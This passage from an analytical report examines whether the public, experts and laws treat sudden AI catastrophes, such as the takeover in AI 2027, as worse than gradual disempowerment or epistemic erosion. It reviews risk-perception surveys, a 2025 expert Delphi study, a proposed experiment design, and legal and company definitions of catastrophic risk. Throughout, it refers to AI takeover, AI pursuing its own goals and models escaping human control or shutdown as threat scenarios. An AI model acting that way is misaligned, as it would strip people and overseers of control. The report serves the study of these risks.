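Benefits also lower risk ratings. Participants seemed unable to judge a hazard apart from what they gained from it, so Gregory and Mendelsohn treat the ratings as "net" judgments of whether a technology leaves people better or worse off. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, many studies have found that people see useful technologies as safer. This matters most for gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence during years of a booming economy and cheap, capable services. People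 living through it might rate its risk as low even if they would have rated a written description of the outcome much higher. The same applies to the two prosperous years before the attack in AI 2027.

The correlation between perceived risk and the wish to see a risk reduced was also much weaker in 2013 than in 1978. In 1978, it was 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. In the 2013 replication, it was 0.19 and 0.25, and neither figure was statistically significant.

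### Ratings of generative AI

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues measured dread and unknown risk for today's AI tools. In April 2025 they surveyed 300 Italian workers online, 156 in information technology and 144 in other sectors. Participants read short definitions of seven digital hazards and rated the overall risk of each from 1 ("not risky at all") to 7 ("very risky").

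They then rated each hazard on nine items. The dread score was the average of five: how uncontrollable the harm is, how many people face the risk, and how terrifying, fatal and involuntary the risk is. The unknown score was the average of the other four: how delayed and how new the risk is, and how little workers and experts know about it. A factor analysis supported dividing the items into these two groups.

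| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown | Correlation between dread and overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 | 0.30 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 | 0.40 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 | 0.32 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 | 0.44 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 | 0.26 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 | 0.47 |
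| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 | 0.42 |

Generative AI was the only hazard that Carbone and colleagues placed high on both dread and unknown risk. Its unknown risk score was by far the highest of the seven hazards. Its dread score was above the midpoint of the scale but ranked fourth, and its overall risk score was second lowest. Phishing had a slightly lower dread score, but its overall risk score was more than two points higher.

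The pattern resembles that of the 2013 replication. Across the seven averages in the table, overall risk correlates at 0.75 with dread and −0.56 with the unknown score, though seven hazards are too few for precise estimates. People seem to have rated familiar threats as riskier than a new technology whose dangers they could not yet identify.

Another possible explanation is that the definitions led participants to rate attacks as riskier than tools. Participants read that cybercriminals commit phishing, identity theft and credential theft, and that malware can damage computers. The definition of generative AI described a technology that creates text, images and videos, with ChatGPT and Gemini among the examples, and mentioned no harm. The definitions of internet browsing and social media sharing were similarly neutral. Generative AI, internet browsing and social media sharing had the three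 lowest risk ratings.

Participants also disagreed more about the overall risk of generative AI than about any other hazard. Those who dreaded it more tended to rate it as riskier, and this correlation was the strongest of the seven. Their ratings of how unknown it was had almost no relationship with how risky they thought it was (−0.05).

The researchers then sorted participants into four groups. The "Vigilant Realists" (12%) dreaded most digital threats but felt they understood them, while the "Under-concerned Optimists" (32%) had the lowest dread. The "Anxious & Uncertain" (25%) scored high on both dread and unknown risk. The "Concerned Bystanders" (30%) scored fairly high on both but did the least to protect themselves online. The groups overlapped heavily, so they are better seen as tendencies than distinct types. In all four, generative AI scored highest on unknown risk. IT workers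 rated their own expertise higher than other workers did, and were more likely to think they were safer than people of similar age and skill.

The study cannot show how people would rate an AI catastrophe, because its participants judged current tools and many probably had everyday problems such as privacy or false information in mind. Its dread score also replaces the scale for killing many people at once with the number of people who face the risk, which can be huge even for a slow harm. The study covered only one of the two parts of suddenness, delay, and combined it with three other items. It does show that something can score high on both factors without getting a high overall risk rating, so the takeover's high scores on both factors in the trial scoring may not mean that people would rate its overall risk as high.

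### Averages and individuals

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, among the psychometric paradigm's most persistent critics, argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. In his view, replications prove little because nearly all of them used the same misleading method.

The main problem with the method is that it averages ratings across people. Suppose that half of the variation in each person's ratings reflects views that everyone shares, and the other half is personal noise. Suppose also that the shared part is the same for dread and for risk. One person's dread and risk ratings would then have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the ratings of 75 people cancels out most of the noise and raises the correlation to 0.99. Both correlations are correct, but the second is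 a poor guide to how well dread predicts any one person's risk ratings.

Real participants disagree a great deal. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), Fox-Glassman and Weber measured 0.37 for perceived risk and 0.32 for whether a hazard kills many people at once. Agreement on perceived risk was 0.50 among the 1978 participants, who came from a more uniform group.

Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, accept that averaging inflates the results, but point out that most studies of individual data also changed the question. The original research tried to explain why people rate nuclear power as riskier than bicycles, while many later studies tried to explain why one person rates nuclear power as riskier than another person does. A characteristic can explain differences between hazards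 well and differences between people badly, so a weak result for people does not refute the original claim about hazards.

In the Italian survey, the correlation between dread and risk is 0.75 across the average ratings of seven hazards. The correlations in the table, which are across people who rated the same hazard, are only 0.26 to 0.47. They are lower partly because individual ratings are noisier than averages and partly because the question is different.

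Later work gives the paradigm moderate support. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) concludes that its typical factors explain individual participants' judgments better than researchers had thought. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) had 382 people rate 24 activities and technologies, nine of them new and related to concerns such as global warming and fake news on the internet. The dread and unknown factors appeared again in the averaged ratings, so the method can handle hazards that are slow and not obviously deadly. The individual ratings supported the two factors only modestly.

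A prediction that the public will dread a takeover more than gradual disempowerment is about averages. Many individuals could still dread gradual disempowerment more, for example because they dismiss a takeover as science fiction.

### Missing characteristics and shifting factors

A factor analysis can find patterns only among the scales that researchers include, and Sjöberg argues that an important one was missing, the sense that a technology is unnatural or immoral. Sjöberg (2000), in *Perceived risk and tampering with nature*, tested this idea in two large surveys, one about nuclear waste and the other about a possible disaster like Chernobyl. "Tampering with nature" predicted perceived risk much better than the standard characteristics did, and those characteristics lost most or all of their predictive power when the analysis included both. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology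 risks and attitudes*, also describes tampering with nature as important to whether people accept a technology.

These surveys explain why people disagree about a single hazard, which is the second of the two questions that Bronfman and colleagues distinguish. They do not show that tampering would explain the differences among 30 hazards equally well. Calling a technology "tampering" is also close to condemning it, so people who already oppose nuclear power may call it both unnatural and risky without the first judgment causing the second.

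Even so, the objection matters for AI, because someone who thinks it wrong to build machines that surpass humans has the same reason to condemn both a quick takeover and a slow handover of power. If moral objections like this one drive perceived risk, speed should matter less than the dread scores suggest.

The psychometric approach may also leave out differences among the people doing the rating. According to cultural theory, people fear the hazards that threaten the kind of society they favor. *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1998) compared this theory with the psychometric approach in a survey of 129 residents of Norwich, England. Psychometric characteristics explained far more of the variation in perceived risk than cultural outlook did. The comparison gives the psychometric approach somewhat of an advantage, because a rating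 of how dreadful a hazard is is naturally closer to a rating of its risk than a general view of society is.

Researchers also disagree about whether newness increases perceived risk. Sjöberg (2006) concludes from several decades of work that it has little effect, and Gregory and Mendelsohn found no significant effect after accounting for other characteristics. But in the 2013 replication, each one-point move toward newness added 14.4 points to perceived risk. So it is unclear whether the novelty of AI takeover and gradual disempowerment would make them seem riskier.

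The factors can change with the hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analyzed Americans' ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, catastrophic impact, gut-level dread and fatality belonged to the dread factor, and being unknown to the public and to scientists belonged to the unknown factor. In two of the cases, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

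If those two characteristics did not count toward dread for AI either, the trial scores would change little. Takeover would average about 6.3 and gradual disempowerment 4.5, almost the same gap as before. The prediction for slow harms is less secure because delay, which accounts for the whole difference between the two scenarios' unknown scores, did not consistently belong to the unknown factor.

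## Does the public worry more about sudden AI catastrophes?

Surveys give little evidence that people worry more about sudden AI catastrophes than gradual ones. When asked to rate a range of AI risks, people often rate misinformation and job losses above superintelligence and extinction. But large majorities also say in polls that they worry about human survival. Neither result shows much about whether speed affects worry, because the scenarios differ in many other ways.

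### A ranking of 16 concerns

The website Clearer Thinking ran one of the few surveys that roughly cover all four scenarios. In October 2025 it recruited 403 people in the United States online and showed them 16 concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order. Participants rated each concern from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The table shows some of the ranks from *Study Report* by Travis M., next to the scenario that each concern most resembles. The matches are approximate and were made for this report.

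| Rank out of 16 | Concern | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | Epistemic erosion |
| 4 | Elimination of jobs | Spread-out economic harm |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AIs | Gradual disempowerment |
| 11 | Inequality | Spread-out economic harm |
| 13 | Superintelligence | Abrupt takeover |

Apart from inequality, this order is the reverse of the dread averages in the trial scoring, where takeover came first and epistemic erosion last.

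The top three concerns (misinformation, scams and authoritarian control) ranked clearly ahead of those in fifth place and below. Many neighboring concerns below the top three had overlapping 95% confidence intervals, so the gap between seventh and thirteenth place may be small. Every concern except the suffering of AI systems averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), so superintelligence also worried people, but less than most other concerns on the list.

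The wording of the definitions may partly explain the ranking. Superintelligence was defined as a "hypothetical scenario", while ceding control was described as a trend that could already be under way. Neither definition specified how fast the change would happen. Travis M. suggests that people worried least about AI suffering partly because it seems so speculative, and considers superintelligence similarly speculative. If so, superintelligence may have ranked low because people found it unlikely, whether or not they thought it would be terrible.

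How much people worried also depended heavily on the person. Participants who worried more about one concern tended to worry more about the others (average correlation 0.48), and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Many participants seem to have had a general level of worry about AI that they adjusted somewhat for each concern.

To test the effect of vividness, Clearer Thinking randomly assigned 200 survey participants to read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the other 203 also read a longer description with examples. In the longer description of superintelligence, Clearer Thinking asked readers to imagine a billion coordinated AIs, each smarter than any human, and warned of the end of all life on Earth. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

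Travis M. concludes that the extra detail made no difference, but the data are also compatible with a modest effect. A quarter of participants had an average concern of 2 or less and the median was 2.63, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.9. With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error would be around ±0.18 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.3. The 0.14 difference is also an average over all 16 concerns, most of which are not catastrophes. Vivid detail might affect worry about a takeover more than worry about plagiarism.

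### Ratings of likelihood and severity

A survey can measure perceived severity more closely by asking about it separately from likelihood. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In the last experiment, 4,800 Americans rated existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and benefits of AI. They rated whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it occurred.

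Participants rated existential risks clearly lower than immediate risks on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried" about present risks. That goes somewhat beyond these ratings, which show that people found present harms more likely but don't show that they found them worse.

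Surprisingly, participants gave extinction and biased algorithms equal impact ratings. The wording of the question may be the reason, since it asked how "significant" each outcome would be. A significant outcome can be good or bad, and participants rated the benefits of AI about as high as the risks. Someone could also reasonably rate both extinction and widespread discrimination as highly significant.

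In an earlier survey, conducted in October 2023 with a different impact scale, both US voters and AI researchers judged existential AI risks to be considerably more severe than other AI risks, but much less likely. The survey, reported in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), asked 396 registered voters and 118 researchers about 18 risks. Participants used one slider to estimate each risk's chance of happening in the next decade or two, and another to rate its impact on society from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Voters rated the risks as both likelier and more severe than the researchers did.

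Most of the scenarios compared here had a counterpart among the 18 risks. One risk was "knowledge deterioration", in which people lose the ability to determine what is true. The impact question described it as "a gradual distortion of knowledge". Other risks included job losses, extreme inequality, rule by AI against the wishes of most people, the collapse of civilization, and extinction. Knowledge deterioration was grouped with economic risks and accidents, which generally had middling scores on both likelihood and impact.

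This is some of the best evidence that the public considers the most extreme AI outcomes more severe even while thinking them less likely, but it doesn't show that people consider sudden outcomes more severe. The extinction question gave no cause or speed, so participants could imagine deaths within hours or over a century. In the example for civilizational collapse, people hand food production over to automated systems, eventually lose control of it, and then starve. This slow loss of control followed by a fast disaster closely resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe.

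*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* describes a German survey of 71 short AI scenarios that shows how difficult perceived severity is to measure. In the survey, 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts each rated a random 15 of the scenarios. According to Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, the data come mainly from early 2023, although *AI & Society* published the findings later. Scores run from −100 to 100. The table gives the public's average ratings for some of the scenarios.

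| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Personal risk | Value if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −46 |
| makes political decisions | −17 | 63 | −50 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −34 |
| controls what messages we receive | 52 | 56 | −41 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −66 |

The public rated the destruction of humanity as a lower personal risk than a loss of human control or the misuse of AI by criminals. About 230 people rated each scenario, so differences of a few points mean little, but these gaps are larger. The "high expectations" of existential threats that Petrova attributes to citizens were high only compared with those of the experts, who gave the destruction of humanity a likelihood score of −76.

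The value ratings in the last column are the most puzzling. Participants had to assume that each development came true and decide whether it would be positive or negative, so its likelihood should not have mattered. Yet on average they rated criminal misuse as considerably worse than the end of humanity. The experts also rated criminal misuse as worse (−92, compared with −81 for the end of humanity).

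Few people would probably hold this view on reflection. More plausibly, people who thought extinction absurd did not take the question seriously. The typical participant also took less than ten minutes to give 75 ratings and answer a set of personal questions. The researchers themselves describe the answers as quick emotional evaluations rather than thoughtful weighing of outcomes. So even when people are told to assume that a catastrophe happens, their disbelief may still affect how severe they rate it.

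### Headlines, timelines and campaign messages

Hoes and Gilardi ran an experiment to test the "distraction hypothesis", the claim that talk of AI destroying humanity makes people care less about the harm AI does today. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none.

The existential headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on five-point scales in two of the experiments. They did not consistently lower ratings of immediate harms. The main sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests (p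 = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the estimated effect was slightly positive and far from significant.

If dread of a sudden catastrophe distracted people from slower harms, these experiments would probably have shown some sign of it. But the participants read only a few headlines and answered soon afterward. Governments and charities may also respond differently, since they have to divide limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show whether existential narratives affect funding and regulatory attention.

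The experiments also compared distant risks with present ones, which is not the same as comparing sudden risks with gradual ones. Misinformation is already happening but could get worse quickly or slowly, and a distant catastrophe could unfold over an afternoon or several decades.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of nearness in time more directly. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 US adults about AI that could replace people in many professions. Three randomly assigned groups read that experts expected such AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group received no timeline.

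UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but also that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised their worry. These two findings are hard to reconcile. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible. Either way, the effects were small, and support for policies such as retraining programs or a universal basic income hardly changed.

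These results suggest that nearness can both raise and lower worry. A catastrophe expected next year should feel more urgent, but it may also be harder to believe. Speed could have a similar effect, since a takeover within a few days might sound more frightening but less plausible than one that takes decades. The experiment did not test this, because it varied when the technology would arrive, not how quickly people would then lose their jobs.

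Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction fail to win public support. They tested messages about several AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they openly want to build public demand for AI regulation. They therefore have a practical reason to find out which messages work, but also an interest in concluding that campaigners need a new strategy. They consider existential risk real and serious.

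Their explanations for the result are compatible with people finding extinction extremely bad. One is that reminders of death make people defensive, so a message could fail because its subject is so dreadful that people avoid or dismiss it. Another is that people underestimate exponential growth, which would make a scenario like AI 2027 feel unrealistic. A third is that nobody has experienced an AI takeover, whereas most people can easily imagine losing a job or worrying about a child. How well a message mobilizes people is therefore a poor measure of how severe they think the outcome would be.

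### High worry about human survival

Polls from 2026 seem to contradict the low rankings of existential risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released in September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports another poll from the same month, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of this.

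Much of the contradiction disappears when one separates how much people worry about a harm from where they rank it among others. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about human survival and still be more concerned about ten other things. In the Clearer Thinking survey, superintelligence ranked thirteenth, but average concern about it was above "somewhat concerned". Quinnipiac asked people about survival without asking them to compare it with a long list of other harms.

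Pessimism about slower harms is also widespread. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten US adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. This figure measures expectation rather than worry, so it is not directly comparable with Quinnipiac's 73%, but it does not suggest that fear of extinction has overshadowed economic concerns.

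Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The kind of takeover in AI 2027 is apparently not most people's greatest fear. But these answers don't show whether people worry more about sudden or gradual harm, because humans could misuse AI for a single attack or for decades of surveillance.

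Worry about AI causing human extinction can change a lot in a few years. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in both 2023 and 2026. Extinction was as bad an outcome for liberals in 2026 as in 2023, so their worry probably grew because they came to see it as more likely, heard about it more often, or trusted AI companies less.

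### Why worry is a poor measure of severity

Worry also reflects how likely and how near an outcome seems, so a ranking of worries cannot show on its own which outcome people consider worst. Suppose someone rates the severity of an abrupt takeover at 90 out of 100 and gradual disempowerment at 45, but thinks the takeover has a 5% chance and disempowerment a 20% chance. Multiplying severity by probability gives 4.5 for the takeover and 9 for disempowerment, so this person could sensibly worry twice as much about disempowerment despite rating it half as severe.

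People may not multiply in this way, but they do mix these considerations. In 2023 many prominent researchers and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In an American survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a follow-up by the same group, found that 23.4% of the responses from people who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Others answered that AI was not yet a threat, often adding that other dangers were more imminent. These objections concern likelihood and nearness, so someone who raises them may still consider extinction the worst possible outcome.

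The scenarios in these surveys differ in more than speed, so even a perfect measure of severity would not isolate its effect. Superintelligence and misinformation differ in how many people might die, whether the AI has goals of its own, and whether the harm is already visible. Ceding control and superintelligence are a closer pair, but Clearer Thinking illustrated the first with advertising and video recommendations and the second with the end of all life. If people had ranked superintelligence first, it could have been because of the deaths rather than the suddenness. It actually ranked thirteenth, which is equally hard to interpret because of the same differences.

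### An experiment that varies only speed

No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond to the same AI catastrophe at different speeds. A simple experiment would randomly assign participants to read one of two descriptions of a future in which AI systems run governments and the economy. In both, nobody dies, people live comfortably and no human has any influence over important decisions. Both groups read that this future has a 5% chance of happening. In one description, humans lose control during a single week in 2055, and in the other they lose it gradually from 2040 to 2070.

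The dates matter because a gradual loss does some of its harm before it is complete. If both processes ended in 2070, people in the gradual version would have less control during the preceding 30 years, and participants could reasonably call that version worse for this reason alone. If both began in 2040, the sudden version would do more harm. To keep the total equal, let T be some later year at which the comparison ends. A sudden and complete loss of control in year s causes a total loss of

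T − s

measured in years without control. A steady loss from year a to year b causes

(b − a)/2 + (T − b) = T − (a + b)/2

since people lose half of their control on average between a and b, and all of it afterward. The totals are equal when s = (a + b)/2, so the sudden loss should come at the midpoint of the gradual one. For a process that runs from 2040 to 2070, the midpoint is 2055. By 2100, people in either version would have lost the equivalent of 45 years of control.

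Participants should then rate severity, likelihood, worry and dread separately. The severity question should ask them to suppose that the event has happened. The likelihood rating is still necessary because people may not accept the 5% figure and may find one version less believable. Dread should have its own question because Carbone and colleagues found that a technology can score fairly high on dread but low on overall risk.

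Participants may also assume that a slow process gives people time to stop it. The experiment could test this by telling half of each group that nobody could stop the process once it began or undo it afterward, and not telling the other half. If the sudden version seemed worse only to participants who weren't told this, it was probably because they imagined that people would have chances to stop or undo the gradual one. If it also seemed worse to those who were told, something else about suddenness would be affecting their judgment.

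Rating scales have a further limitation, because people may give the highest score to both versions. A choice between gambles avoids this. Participants could say what chance of the gradual catastrophe would be as bad as a 10% chance of the sudden one. If someone answers 15%, and if that person values gambles by expected utility, then

0.10 × severity of sudden = 0.15 × severity of gradual

and the sudden catastrophe is 1.5 times as severe in that person's eyes. The result is only approximate, because people often misjudge small probabilities, but it has no upper limit of the kind that a ten-point scale has.

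The experiment would need roughly 3,100 people, about 780 in each of its four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations in the effect of speed due to the information about correction. Detecting a difference of that size between two groups with the same probability would take about 390 people in each. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 people for each of their first two experiments, so a sample of 3,100 is feasible.

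A second pair of descriptions should have the same number of people dying, either in one day or over 30 years. Many people may care little about the speed of a peaceful loss of influence but a great deal about whether a billion people die at once.

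## Do experts and laws give more weight to sudden harms?

AI experts do not consistently rate sudden harms as more severe than gradual ones. When 272 of them rated AI risks in late 2025, concentrated power and false information ranked in the top five alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Laws and company safety rules give much more weight to sudden harms, mainly because of how they define a catastrophe. This emphasis could exist even if the people who wrote the rules felt no dread.

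### How 272 experts graded severity

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study's three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. Experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030.

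For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. Saeri and colleagues defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
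| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy |

A risk's mean severity is the average level, weighted by the probabilities:

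mean severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

This number combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is, so it differs from perceived severity as defined earlier. Very different risks can also have the same mean. For example, the mean is 3.5 both for a risk that is equally likely to be substantial or severe and for one with a 62.5% chance of catastrophe and a 37.5% chance of negligible harm.

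The table shows the five risks with the highest means. The third column is for a "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. The last column is for a scenario in which they take "pragmatic", cost-effective measures.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% confidence interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
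| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The means are so close that their order in the table is almost meaningless. Only weapons and cyberattacks are mostly sudden. Power usually concentrates over years, and false information does its damage through many small errors. Dangerous capabilities could lead to sudden or gradual harm, and an AI race is a cause of harm rather than a harm itself.

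The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. These chances can't be added together because the categories overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

Three other risks closely match the scenarios compared here. AI pursuing its own goals, the closest to an abrupt takeover, had about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 9% with pragmatic measures. Inequality and unemployment still had an 11% chance with those measures. Loss of human agency, which resembles gradual disempowerment, ranked outside the top five for mean severity and had a 5–10% chance with pragmatic measures.

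So with modest precautions, the experts considered economic harm slightly more likely to reach catastrophic levels than misaligned AI. The difference is small, and the groups rating the two risks only partly overlapped, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. But the result is hard to reconcile with a strong expert bias toward sudden harms. In their comments, the experts attributed the persistence of inequality and power centralization largely to forces such as economies of scale, which technical safeguards would not remove.

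### Concern and graded severity

Saeri and colleagues also let every expert choose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%), large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Loss of consensus reality, in which personalized misinformation leaves people without a shared picture of the world, is close to epistemic erosion. It was among the top five concerns but not among the top five risks for severity.

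The two rankings also differed for overreliance on AI, which was eighth among top concerns but 20th in severity. One expert who chose it described a gradual loss of human judgment that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", and is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. On the severity scale, an expert could record deaths from bad medical advice or money lost through careless use, but the scale has no column for a decline in people's ability to think for themselves. It also has none for loss of human agency, although an extreme case might count as a loss of rights or democracy.

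Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations for such gaps. The experts may have cared about things that the scale does not fully capture, or a risk outside their own field may have seemed more prominent to them. The second explanation is possible because all the experts chose top concerns, but only self-identified specialists in a risk graded it. Determining which explanation is right would require comparing the same people's answers to both questions.

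### How a scale can favor one kind of harm

A scale does not need to mention speed to affect how sudden and gradual harms compare. Suppose that one hazard will kill 3 million people at a steady rate over 30 years. A second hazard will kill 3 million people in one day, which is equally likely to fall in any of those 30 years. Over the first five years, both have the same expected death toll:

steady hazard: 3 million × 5/30 = 500,000 deaths

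sudden hazard: 5/30 × 3 million = 500,000 expected deaths

On the Delphi scale, however, the steady hazard is certain to be "severe", while the sudden one has a one-in-six chance of being "catastrophic" and is otherwise negligible. The sudden hazard ranks first by chance of catastrophe (17% to 0%), but the steady one ranks first by mean severity (4.0 to 1.7). The choice of statistic alone reverses the order, without any influence from people's feelings about the hazards.

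In the Delphi results, for example, false information had a higher mean severity than AI pursuing its own goals, but a lower chance of catastrophe. The most widely repeated finding, that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, uses the second measure, which gives more weight to sudden harms.

A five-year horizon can also exclude most of the harm from a process that starts slowly. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers chose five years because it was near enough for grounded judgments and long enough to include emerging risks. But if people gradually lose influence over 30 years, and the economy booms for the first ten, almost none of the harm falls within the horizon. One expert worried that loss of human agency would be neglected over the next five years, even though "all the leverage for avoiding the worst case scenarios" might fall in that period. Kokotajlo makes a similar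 point about AI takeover, that the last chance to prevent it can come long before it happens.

Thresholds set in money can have the opposite effect. An expert pointed out that if 1 million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were unemployed for a year, the loss would be $100 billion. That counts as catastrophic on the scale, even if society as a whole became richer. Gradual harms can therefore easily reach the top level if their losses can be added up in dollars.

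The scale's top level, level 5, also covers both the death of 2 million people and the death of everyone, so an expert who believes that a takeover would end humanity cannot rate it as more severe than a harm that kills 2 million. The ten kinds of harm may not be equivalent either. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also warn that experts may find the thresholds easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social and economic changes, which could distort the severity estimates.

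### Laws and company frameworks

Legal definitions favor sudden harms more directly. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

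The takeover in AI 2027 would easily meet this definition, but gradual disempowerment would not, because it has no single incident and need not involve any of the listed behavior. The single-incident requirement can also exclude deaths. If a chatbot contributed to one suicide a week, the total would pass 50 within a year, but no single incident would come close to the threshold.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had no single-incident clause. It set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. But it covered only harm from weapons of mass destruction or from AI conduct that had no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a human did it, so it still excluded slow economic or political harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that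 would bring it closer to California's law.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves more room for gradual harms. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code's description of loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, does not depend on speed. Harmful manipulation includes distorting the beliefs of large populations, which could be part of epistemic erosion. When companies look for further risks, the code treats both rapid onset and difficulty of reversal as reasons to consider a risk systemic.

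Some companies have made speed an explicit criterion. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To be tracked under the framework, a risk also had to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had nearly the same criterion. A slow harm, however large, could therefore qualify only if it was irremediable.

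OpenAI also required a risk to be measurable, and in the same revision it removed persuasion from the tracked categories and left it to its other policies. Companies revise these frameworks often, so the 2025 wording reflects their reasoning at the time rather than a settled standard.

There are good reasons for such definitions. A law has to specify what a company must do, and a regulator may have to prove in court that the company did not do it. Investigators can often trace a cyberattack to a particular model. They would have much more trouble showing how much one model contributed to a ten-year fall in wages, which would also depend on interest rates, trade and the decisions of thousands of employers.

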